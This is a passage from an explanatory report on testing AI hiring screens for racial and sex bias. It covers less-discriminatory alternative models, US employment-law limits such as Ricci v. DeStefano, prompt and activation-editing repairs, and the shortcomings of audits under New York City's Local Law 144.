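A screen that made no mistakes would have no equally accurate alternative, so its ratio of 0.60 could not change without a loss of accuracy. Résumé scores are far from perfect, so Black and colleagues expect that a developer can almost always find a less discriminatory model, though they don't promise a large reduction in discrimination. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) is more cautious, concluding only that accuracy and fairness need not always conflict.

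Multiplicity can also make individual rejections arbitrary. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) describes a hypothetical Ontario employer with two hiring models that perform equally well and treat groups equally, but give different results for some candidates. If the employer uses one model, a candidate whom only the other would pass is rejected because of a choice that has nothing to do with her.

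The best-documented search for an alternative model took place in lending. Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, let an independent monitor test its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants, then tried every subset of the model's inputs and varied its training settings. It found several models with smaller gaps whose performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around Upstart's measure. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would unacceptably reduce accuracy. By then the work had taken almost two years, and Upstart had replaced the model under study.

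### A search with four prompts

A hospital using a general-purpose model can't retrain it, but it can rewrite the prompt in minutes. Suppose it uses each of four prompts to score its 800 audited applications and the original résumés of 200 nurses whose supervisors later rated their work. For each prompt, it sets the cutoff so that 355 applicants pass, as before, because changing the number who pass would also change the ratio.

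| Prompt | White pass rate | Black pass rate | Impact ratio | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall "fit" (current) | 50% | 35% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Overall "fit", plus an instruction not to discriminate | 49% | 36% | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Checklist of critical tasks from the job analysis | 47% | 40% | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Nursing licence only, with a lottery among those who have one | 45% | 44% | 0.99 | 0.03 |

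The licence check has the best ratio of selection rates but barely predicts performance, so it doesn't serve the hospital equally well. The checklist prompt looks like the alternative because it satisfies the four-fifths rule, its gap in selection rates is just short of significance (z = 1.9), and its correlation with performance is only 0.01 lower than the original screen's.

That 0.01 difference in validity is far too small for the study to detect. If the two prompts' scores correlate at 0.8, the margin of error on the difference is about ±0.09. By the Upstart monitor's reasoning, the checklist prompt counts as equivalent because the difference falls within that margin. Under the Justice Department's rule, the same uncertainty makes the checklist prompt's effectiveness debatable, so the hospital may keep the current prompt. Poor data therefore make it easier to call two models equal under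 the monitor's reasoning, but easier for an employer to keep its current model under the department's rule. A hospital can avoid some of this problem by deciding, before it sees any results, how much validity it would give up.

The employer then cross-validates the chosen prompt on other applicants and nurses. Black and colleagues recommend testing a reduction in disparity as rigorously as accuracy, and they expect an employer to record why it stopped searching for alternatives. A hospital with only 12 nurses would have to compare the prompts' correct-choice rates instead of their correlations with performance.

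If the hospital finds the checklist prompt but keeps the old one, its records give a rejected nurse evidence of an alternative that would otherwise be hard to prove. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against searching for alternatives at all. Under the duty that Black and colleagues propose, avoiding the search would not protect the hospital, because a court would presume that an employer with no search process had not met its obligation.

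### Adjusting scores by race

A 1991 law bars employers from fixing a failing screen by adjusting test scores or cutoffs on the basis of race, sex or another Title VII trait. The ban covers race norming, in which some employment agencies ranked each test score only against those of applicants of the same race, so a 70 from one applicant could count for more than a 75 from another.

The hospital therefore can't add five points to every Black applicant's score, or pass White applicants at 70 and Black applicants at 65. Writing the bonus into the prompt would be no safer. Arguing that a résumé score isn't a "test", a word the provision doesn't define, would help the hospital little, because another part of the EEOC's text makes an employment practice unlawful if race was "a motivating factor", even if the employer also had other reasons.

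It can lower the cutoff for everyone. Whether it can do so after seeing the results is a harder question.

### Discarding results: *Ricci v. DeStefano*

In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams to its firefighters. On the captain's exam, 64% of White candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. On the lieutenant's exam, 58.1% of White, 31.6% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates passed. The city refused to use the results, and 17 White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed sued.

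In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who sued New Haven for discarding its promotion exam results. The Court held that the city had acted because of race, however good its intentions. An employer may take such race-based action to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. Besides a statistical gap, the employer needs strong evidence that the test is not job-related or that it would be refusing an equally valid alternative with less impact. New Haven had neither kind of evidence, since the exam's designers had analyzed both jobs in detail.

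The city had suggested two ways of recalculating the scores. One was to cut the written exam's weight from 60% to 30%. The Court saw no evidence that this was equally valid and thought it might break the 1991 ban. The other was banding, which treats close scores as tied. The Court held that adopting banding after seeing the results, to make minority candidates' scores appear higher, would have been illegal. But it also wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

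The hospital therefore takes less legal risk if it introduces the checklist prompt for its next vacancy than if it rescores the 800 people who have already applied. Rescoring would cost some White applicants who had passed their interviews because of a change the hospital made after looking at results by race. The hospital has better evidence to justify rescoring than New Haven had for its decision, because it never validated the "fit" score and has tested an alternative. Under the Justice Department's reading, though, almost any screen is job-related, so an employer would rarely have the strong basis it needs. Interviewing everyone above a lower cutoff is less risky than rescoring, because nobody who passed loses an interview.

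### Is choosing a model for its ratio discrimination?

Even if the hospital makes the change before anyone applies, it still chose the checklist prompt partly because of its effect on Black applicants. Lawyers disagree about whether that choice is itself disparate treatment.

Black and colleagues argue that it isn't, because every applicant faces the same model and no decision about an individual depends on that person's race. They contrast this with the college admissions programs that the Supreme Court struck down in 2023, where race could determine whether a particular student was admitted. That ruling also rested on a constitutional clause that doesn't directly bind private employers. Black and colleagues concede that some other techniques, such as training a model to equalize selection rates, may raise legal concerns.

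The Office of Legal Counsel's rule against neutral changes meant to alter the racial balance weighs against switching to the checklist. In the table, 250 White applicants pass under the current prompt and 235 under the checklist. If the two prompts are equally valid, the ratio is the only reason to switch, and the provision on motivating factors seems to apply.

This argument goes too far. Title VII makes it unlawful to refuse an equally effective alternative with less impact, and Congress can hardly have meant to make adopting one unlawful too. The office still treats such a refusal as a sign of likely discrimination, so an employer that knows about the checklist prompt would be at risk whether it refused the prompt or adopted it for its effect on the ratio. *Ricci*'s passage on test design supports allowing the employer to adopt the prompt, though the Court was not discussing a choice between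 two finished tests. The case for allowing the choice is good when the hospital makes it before people apply, but much weaker for rescoring people who already have.

A hospital can reduce the risk by changing its screen for a reason that would hold whatever the adverse-impact ratio was. Years of experience barely predict performance, for example, which is reason enough to drop them from the screen.

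Recent federal policy gives employers more reason to be cautious when changing a screen. On June 29, 2026, the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, which had allowed employers to act on an analysis showing actual or potential adverse impact. Employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on the guidelines as a defense, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission* explains that the agency's enforcement plan also prioritizes disparate treatment over disparate impact. A White applicant who objects to the new prompt may now get more help from the EEOC than a Black applicant who objects to the old one. Keeping the old prompt is also risky, because private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026)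 reports that former EEOC leaders consider the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers.

### Do the usual repairs work?

Deleting names is easy but does little to raise the impact ratio, because résumés still list colleges, languages and clubs that can indicate race or sex, and qualifications may also differ between groups. In the Eightfold study, one general-purpose model had an impact ratio as low as 0.64 on résumés without names.

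Karvonen and Marks found that telling the model not to discriminate worked in simple prompts but not reliably in realistic ones. They tried four versions of the instruction: a reminder of the law, a longer warning about legal consequences, an instruction to check for hidden assumptions, and a detailed statement of fairness principles. For some combinations of model, employer details and instruction, the gap still reached 15 percentage points.

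The same researchers had more success editing the model itself. As a language model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks ran each model on invented cases that differed only in the person's race or sex, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference between the averages. That gave them a direction, *u*, along which the model registers race, and another for sex. They then changed every activation *v* as the model read a résumé:

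v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 4 and the other −2, the midpoint is 1, and the edit moves a résumé from 3.5 to 1. Every résumé ends up at the same point along the direction, so the model can no longer use it to tell the groups apart.

The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below one. It also worked when a college affiliation was the only clue to race, although the researchers had found the direction using other clues. An earlier attempt by other researchers, on smaller models, removed only about half the bias and worked poorly on new prompts.

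After editing, scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings that had shown no bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. Neither result measures whether the edited models still picked the better candidate, so an employer would have to test that.

Editing requires access to the model's internals, so an employer cannot edit a model it can reach only through a company's interface. The experiment covered only Black and White candidates and men and women. The edit's legality is also untested. A plaintiff could argue that it alters scores by race, because the size of the shift depends on the race the model detects. But the edit is more like deleting a name, since it removes information and gives no group a bonus.

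The edit can also lower the impact ratio, because treating applicants equally can widen the gap in pass rates. The gaps that Karvonen and Marks removed favored Black and female candidates. If the hospital's model had been giving Black applicants a similar advantage of six percentage points, removing it would cut their pass rate from 35% to 29% and the ratio from 0.70 to 0.58.

If the model abstains when candidates' scores are close, it can't break ties by name or position in the list. But somebody still has to choose, and recruiters tend to follow whatever recommendation they see. A lottery among tied candidates avoids that problem. The hospital should decide in advance how close scores must be to count as tied, based on the score's measured error. Otherwise it repeats the banding that the Supreme Court rejected.

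Replacing the résumé score is the most expensive repair, and it may not reduce adverse impact. If the hospital's applicants differ on a work sample by the average White–Black gap of 0.67 standard deviations, a cutoff that passes half of the White applicants passes a quarter of the Black applicants. The ratio of Black to White pass rates would be 0.50, lower than under the old screen, though the hospital would have a much stronger defence.

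Structured interviews predict performance better and would give a ratio of 0.82 at the same cutoff, but interviewing 800 applicants for half an hour each would take 400 hours. The hospital might instead use the model only to confirm licences, then ask everyone who remains a few structured questions by phone. The evidence for structured interviews doesn't carry over to written answers that a language model scores, and applicants can have a chatbot write those answers.

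### When to audit again

After any change to the parser, prompt, model or cutoff, the hospital should repeat the whole audit, because rerunning only the test that failed would miss a side effect like the one in the editing example. Running the name test and computing pass rates on archived applications takes an afternoon. If only the cutoff changes, the hospital can reuse the stored scores.

The hospital can't learn from archived applications how the repaired screen treats new ones, and new data arrive slowly. With 50 White and 30 Black applicants a month, the gap in pass rates has a standard error of about 11 points, so the hospital can't use one month's figures to tell the repaired gap of 7 points from the old gap of 15. Over ten months the standard error falls to about 3.6 points, enough to notice most large reversals. If the hospital starts recruiting somewhere new, it needs to recalculate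 the pass rates even though the screen is the same.

The hospital can guard against a vendor's unannounced updates by asking for a fixed version in its contract and submitting the same 50 résumés every week. If a single score typically varies by 6.7 points between runs, the average of 50 should rarely move by more than about 2.6 points between weeks. A larger shift suggests that something has changed and calls for a full audit. An update could also change how the model responds to names without changing the average, so some of the 50 should be pairs that differ only in the name.

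## Audits required by law: New York City's rule and other jurisdictions

No federal law makes the hospital repeat its audit every year or publish the result, but New York City's Local Law 144 may require both if the hospital recruits there. Employers in the city cannot use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary online. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the rules took effect on July 5, 2023. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) describes it as the first law to create a system of outside audits for commercial machine-learning software.

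### Which screens the law covers

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, a classification or a recommendation, if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in an employment decision. A language-model screen that returns 84 out of 100, or a yes, produces a simplified output, but whether the law covers it depends on how the employer uses the result.

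New York City's law covers hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making." The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this phrase narrowly. An employer meets the definition by relying on the score alone, giving it more weight than any other single criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law would not apply if a hospital based 30% of its decision on the model's score and 35% each on a recruiter's reading and a skills form, but it would apply if the score counted for 40% and the other two for 30% each.

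One employer may therefore need an audit while another that buys the same product does not. Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the final draft and found that civil-society groups asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" condition, while industry commenters wanted to keep it. The department kept it.

The weight a policy gives a screening score may differ from the weight recruiters give it in practice. In the experiment where people chose candidates with AI advice, participants followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly. If a policy gives the score a one-third weight but a recruiter almost never overrules it, the recruiter relies on the score more than on anything else. The rule's wording would support treating that screen as covered, but an outsider would need the override log to show that reliance.

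The department's definition requires that a computer at least partly choose the inputs and their importance "to improve the accuracy of the prediction or classification". An employer could argue that a chatbot doesn't meet this definition because its developer trained it to predict text, not to rate nurses. The argument seems weak, since the model still sets the weights that produce the rating. An employer has a stronger argument that the law doesn't cover a model that only summarizes each résumé for a recruiter, because a summary is not a score, label or ranking, though it can also influence the recruiter.

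### What the auditor calculates

For a tool that selects or classifies people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios separately for each sex, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The Uniform Guidelines do not require the combinations. The law does not require these calculations for age or disability, which, along with race, are grounds in the lawsuit against Workday.

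The auditor may omit the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data if the published summary explains why and gives the group's size and pass rate. The department's example shows how one applicant can substantially change a small group's ratio. Of 2,571 applicants to an invented employer, 17 are Native American women, and seven of them pass. Their ratio is 0.79, the only one of the 14 ratios below 0.8. If one more had passed, it would have been 0.90.

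Even with this exception, auditors can publish ratios that chance could easily produce, because the rules require no significance test. In the department's second example, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, so the women's ratio is 0.33. But the 14 groups average only 12 people. If every applicant had a 50% chance of a high score, at least one group's ratio would still almost certainly fall below 0.8.

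### The scoring rate

When a tool gives scores, the auditor can use the scoring rate instead of the selection rate. The scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Suppose the hospital scores 100 White and 100 Black applicants and interviews the 20 with the highest scores.

| | White applicants | Black applicants | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 52 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 0.92 |
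| Get an interview | 15 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0.33 |

The hospital could publish the 0.92 and comply with the law. Yet its screen gives White applicants three times the chance of an interview, and the gap is statistically significant (z = 2.4).

The scoring rate can also exaggerate a gap. In the earlier bell curves, Black applicants average 0.3 standard deviations below White applicants. With equal numbers in each group, the scoring-rate ratio is 0.79 however the employer uses the scores. The ratio of actual pass rates is 0.57 if the cutoff passes a tenth of White applicants, and 0.93 if it passes nine-tenths.

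Another problem is likely with language models, which often give many résumés the same score. Suppose a model rates résumés from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to 60% of White and 45% of Black applicants, again with equal numbers in each group. More than half the applicants have a 10, so the median is 10 and nobody scores above it. Both groups' scoring rates are therefore zero, and the ratio between them is undefined. If the hospital interviews everyone with a 10, the ratio of the groups' actual interview rates is 0.75.

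The median is useful when employers share a tool but set different cutoffs, because it gives the auditor one dividing line for all of them. An auditor who has an employer's cutoff can publish the selection rate alongside the scoring rate, since the rules set only minimum requirements for the audit.

### Whose applicants the audit counts

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's actual use, which can come from several employers. An employer may rely on such a pooled audit if it has never used the tool or has contributed its own records, but the rules set no minimum contribution. A retailer could add 50 applications to a vendor's pool of 100,000 and publish a ratio based almost entirely on other companies' applicants. Pooling can also hide gaps in individual jobs, as it did at pymetrics.

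If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The rules do not define "statistically significant." The summary must explain why test data was used and describe where it came from. An employer with three years of sufficient records cannot use test data.

According to Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an auditor may also leave out some historical data, such as certain months, if the summary discloses the omission. The disclosure helps only readers who know how much the choice of months can change a ratio.

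### Publication, notices and penalties

The employer must post the summary on the employment section of its website before it uses the tool, and keep it there for at least six months after the last use. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates, the ratios, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. The employer must also state when it began using the tool.

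Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. A line in the job posting or on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process "if available", but the rules do not require employers to offer one.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) gives the fines under New York City's law as $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant.

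New York City's rule also sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet. The employer in the department's "culture fit" example may publish its ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply. The auditor doesn't have to check whether culture fit, which the example doesn't define, is related to the job. A hospital that gave every applicant a random score could pay for an audit, publish ratios close to 1.0 for its larger groups, and comply.

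### What employers have posted

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues trained 155 students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample leaned toward companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

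These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no posted audit may use no covered tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have chosen not to post its audit. Only the employer knows which applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York City jobs.

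Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The six researchers, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, found 44 reports containing 116 audits, from 31 employers and vendors. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024, though the law requires a new audit every year while the employer uses the tool.

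Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio that low. The studies used different samples, and the first figure counts ratios while the second counts audits. An audit that covers sex, race and their combinations can report more than 20 ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%. Some of the low ratios are probably due to chance in small groups. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-White applicants had a rate less than four-fifths of the White rate.

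Missing data make the published ratios hard to trust in either direction. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far a group's pass rate could move if all *x* unknown applicants belonged to it:

s/(n + x) ≤ true pass rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Here n is the number of applicants known to be in the group and s is the number of them who passed. In the earlier hospital example, 54 of the 120 Black applicants who gave their race passed, and 430 applicants of both races left the form blank. The published rate is 45%, but under the formula, the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 88%.

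By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that one group is unlikely to account for all the missing answers. When they divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%. A simpler way to narrow the range would be for the auditor to publish the pass rate of people who left the form blank, which the rules do not require.

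The reports had other defects:

- The researchers could not identify the job in 62% of audits, or the date of the tool's first use, which the law requires, in 86%.
- Test data, used in 16% of reports, sometimes had no visible connection to real applicants. One audit drew its scores from a random-number function, and another produced identical pass rates for every group.
- In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the rules require.
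- Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably repeated results from the same analyses of tools made by HireVue, a vendor of hiring assessments. A reader could not tell how much of each company's own data they contained.

Besides reporting figures, one auditor declared whether a tool had "passed" various standards. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool on any of them.

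### Who the auditors are and what they see

The rules disqualify an auditor who helped use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor also cannot be employed by the employer or vendor, or have a direct financial interest or a material indirect one in either. But the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, and the rules do not stop the auditor from selling the same client other services.

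Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked on these audits or advised on them between July and December 2023. Many had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some thought they could advise a client on reducing bias and remain independent, while others refused to give any advice and rejected the title of auditor. Two pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Interviewees also said that some employers had their own staff do the audit, reasoning that another department counted as independent. That is hard to reconcile with the ban on an employment relationship between auditor and employer.

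A stricter rule would make some audits harder to carry out. One auditor reported having to work closely with clients on their records before a proper audit was possible. A possible compromise, borrowed from financial auditing, is for one firm to prepare the data and another to audit it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes that auditors measure systems against criteria set in advance, as financial auditors do. Common criteria would also make it harder for an employer to shop for a lenient auditor.

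Access to data was a bigger practical problem. The law binds employers, but the vendor usually holds the records, and some vendors cited trade secrets or confidentiality agreements as reasons not to share them. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. This auditor said anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that gave excellent results. Others said auditors sometimes guessed race or sex from names, which the rules prohibit. One client had no records of sex and assumed half its applicants were men.

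The law does not require the vendor to let the auditor run the software, so she can comply by dividing numbers in a spreadsheet that the vendor prepared. Gerchick and colleagues recommend much wider access, through an interface that would let auditors run any test without seeing the vendor's secret parameters. Even with less access, an auditor who can submit résumés to a live language-model screen and see its prompt, cutoff and decision log can run the name test, remove qualifications to see whether the score falls, and calculate the ratio at the real cutoff.

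### Enforcement

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential noncompliance, whereas the department had found one. The 17 instances are only potential violations because whether the law applies depends on how much weight a company gives the score.

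The department missed so much because it had trouble identifying violations when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Enforcement based on complaints has the same weakness, because applicants who don't know that software scored them won't know to complain.

The state audit made 13 recommendations, and the department promised to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells the bias audits that the law requires, so it gains if employers expect stricter enforcement. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

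The department has more capacity now. Sam Levine, who formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since expanded its budget and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks about them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy relies on enforcing existing laws. It is less clear how much of this effort will go to hiring, because most of the initiatives WilmerHale describes concern prices, fees and subscriptions.

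### What testing is for elsewhere

Few other jurisdictions have copied New York City's requirement of an annual outside audit. Jurisdictions differ mainly in whether they require anyone to test a screen and in what happens to the result.

| Jurisdiction | Must anyone test the screen? | What the test is for | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yes, an outside auditor every year | Publication | July 2023 |
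| California | No | Evidence in a discrimination case | October 2025 |
| New Jersey | No | Avoiding or defending a disparate-impact claim | December 2025 |
| Illinois | No | Avoiding a discrimination claim | January 2026 |
| Colorado | Apparently not, under the 2026 replacement law | – | January 2027 |
| European Union | Yes, the provider | Permission to sell or use the system | December 2027 |

California's Civil Rights Council amended the state's employment discrimination rules to address automated systems, effective October 1, 2025. When an applicant sues, the court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. The court may also consider a lack of testing. A New York City audit would help an employer only a little here, because it covers only race and sex and might not use the employer's own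 cutoff. An employer that found a ratio of 0.70 and did nothing would create evidence against itself. California employers must also keep the data from their automated systems for four years, so an applicant's expert can later repeat the calculation.

Separate rules from California's privacy agency come closer to a validity requirement. From January 2027, larger businesses that let software replace human judgment in hiring must let applicants opt out, with some exceptions. One covers a tool that assesses only the ability to do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that claims this exception would need some evidence that its tool works.

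Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, whether or not they intend it. It also bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group and requires them to give notice that they use AI. New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted rules in December 2025 that set out how disparate-impact claims work under state law, including claims about automated hiring tools. Neither state requires an audit, but an employer that never measures its pass rates will not know whether it is breaking the law. These rules matter more now that federal agencies have retreated from disparate-impact enforcement.

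Colorado's 2024 AI law, which went furthest, would have required employers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems every year. The legislature postponed the law to June 30, 2026, and in May 2026 appears to have replaced it with a narrower one that relies on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and human review. The replacement would start in January 2027.

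Connecticut's new duties concern disclosure more than testing. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that since October 1, 2026, employers there that carry out mass layoffs must disclose whether AI contributed to them. The state also appears to have adopted a notice requirement for automated hiring tools, effective October 2027. Reports of these laws conflict even on basic details such as the bill numbers, so employers in both states should check the enacted text.

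The EU AI Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk and puts the main burden on the company that provides it. The provider must use relevant and sufficiently representative data, examine the data for bias, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which it must state in the instructions. Employers must assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that they are using it. These duties were to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

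The accuracy requirement is closer to a validity requirement than anything in New York City's law, but the Act does not require providers to measure accuracy against job performance. A provider could presumably report how well its scores predict recruiters' choices, as Eightfold did for Match Score, which would not show whether the people chosen could do the work. Providers of hiring systems may also certify their own compliance without an outside auditor.

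The Act addresses general-purpose chatbots more directly than New York City's law does. An employer that screens applicants with a system not meant for hiring can legally become that system's provider. The hospital whose recruiter pastes résumés into a chatbot would then have to do the documentation and testing that a vendor would otherwise have done.

### Are mandated audits worth having?

One argument for New York City's law is that almost nothing existed before it. Vendors could claim that an audit had cleared their products without publishing a figure. Now anyone can read at least 116 audits, about half of which contain a ratio worth questioning further. The law also led some companies to examine their own systems. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that some clients first insisted the data must be wrong but later accepted the results, and that others for the first time wrote down how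 their systems worked. One auditor saw the law as a bad first attempt that would make later ones better.

Critics are nevertheless right that these audits certify little. A published ratio may be based on other employers' applicants, rely on a cutoff nobody uses, and cover only a minority of the people who applied. It does not show how changing the name on a résumé affects the screen's output, or whether the screen picks capable workers. Employers and vendors misuse such an audit when they present it as proof that a tool is fair.

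Employers also have an incentive to withhold unfavorable audits. A hospital that posts an impact ratio of 0.70 gives rejected applicants evidence for the first step of a disparate-impact case. If it posts nothing, it risks a fine from an agency that has rarely detected violations. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues about clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool. Readers therefore cannot infer from the published audits how most hiring software behaves.

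Several defects would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues propose creating a central public register, preserving old audits, and requiring employers to register an audit before they use a tool. They also want auditors to report disparities across the whole range of scores and to account for missing data. Requiring the ratio for the employer's own applicants, at the employer's own cutoff and for each job with enough people, would make it more meaningful than any of these changes would. The ten recommendations from Gerchick and colleagues do not include requiring evidence that the tool selects people who can do the job.

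Adding a passing mark to New York City's rule would probably make matters worse by itself, although the lack of one is a common complaint. A ban on every tool with a ratio below 0.8 would rule out some accurate screens and allow some useless ones. The Uniform Guidelines are a better model because they require an employer whose screen has a low ratio to prove that it is related to the job. New York City could adopt the same requirement and make the employer publish the validity evidence next to the ratio. Small employers would struggle to produce a full validity study, but they could at least report whether the screen gives a lower score when a required qualification is missing.
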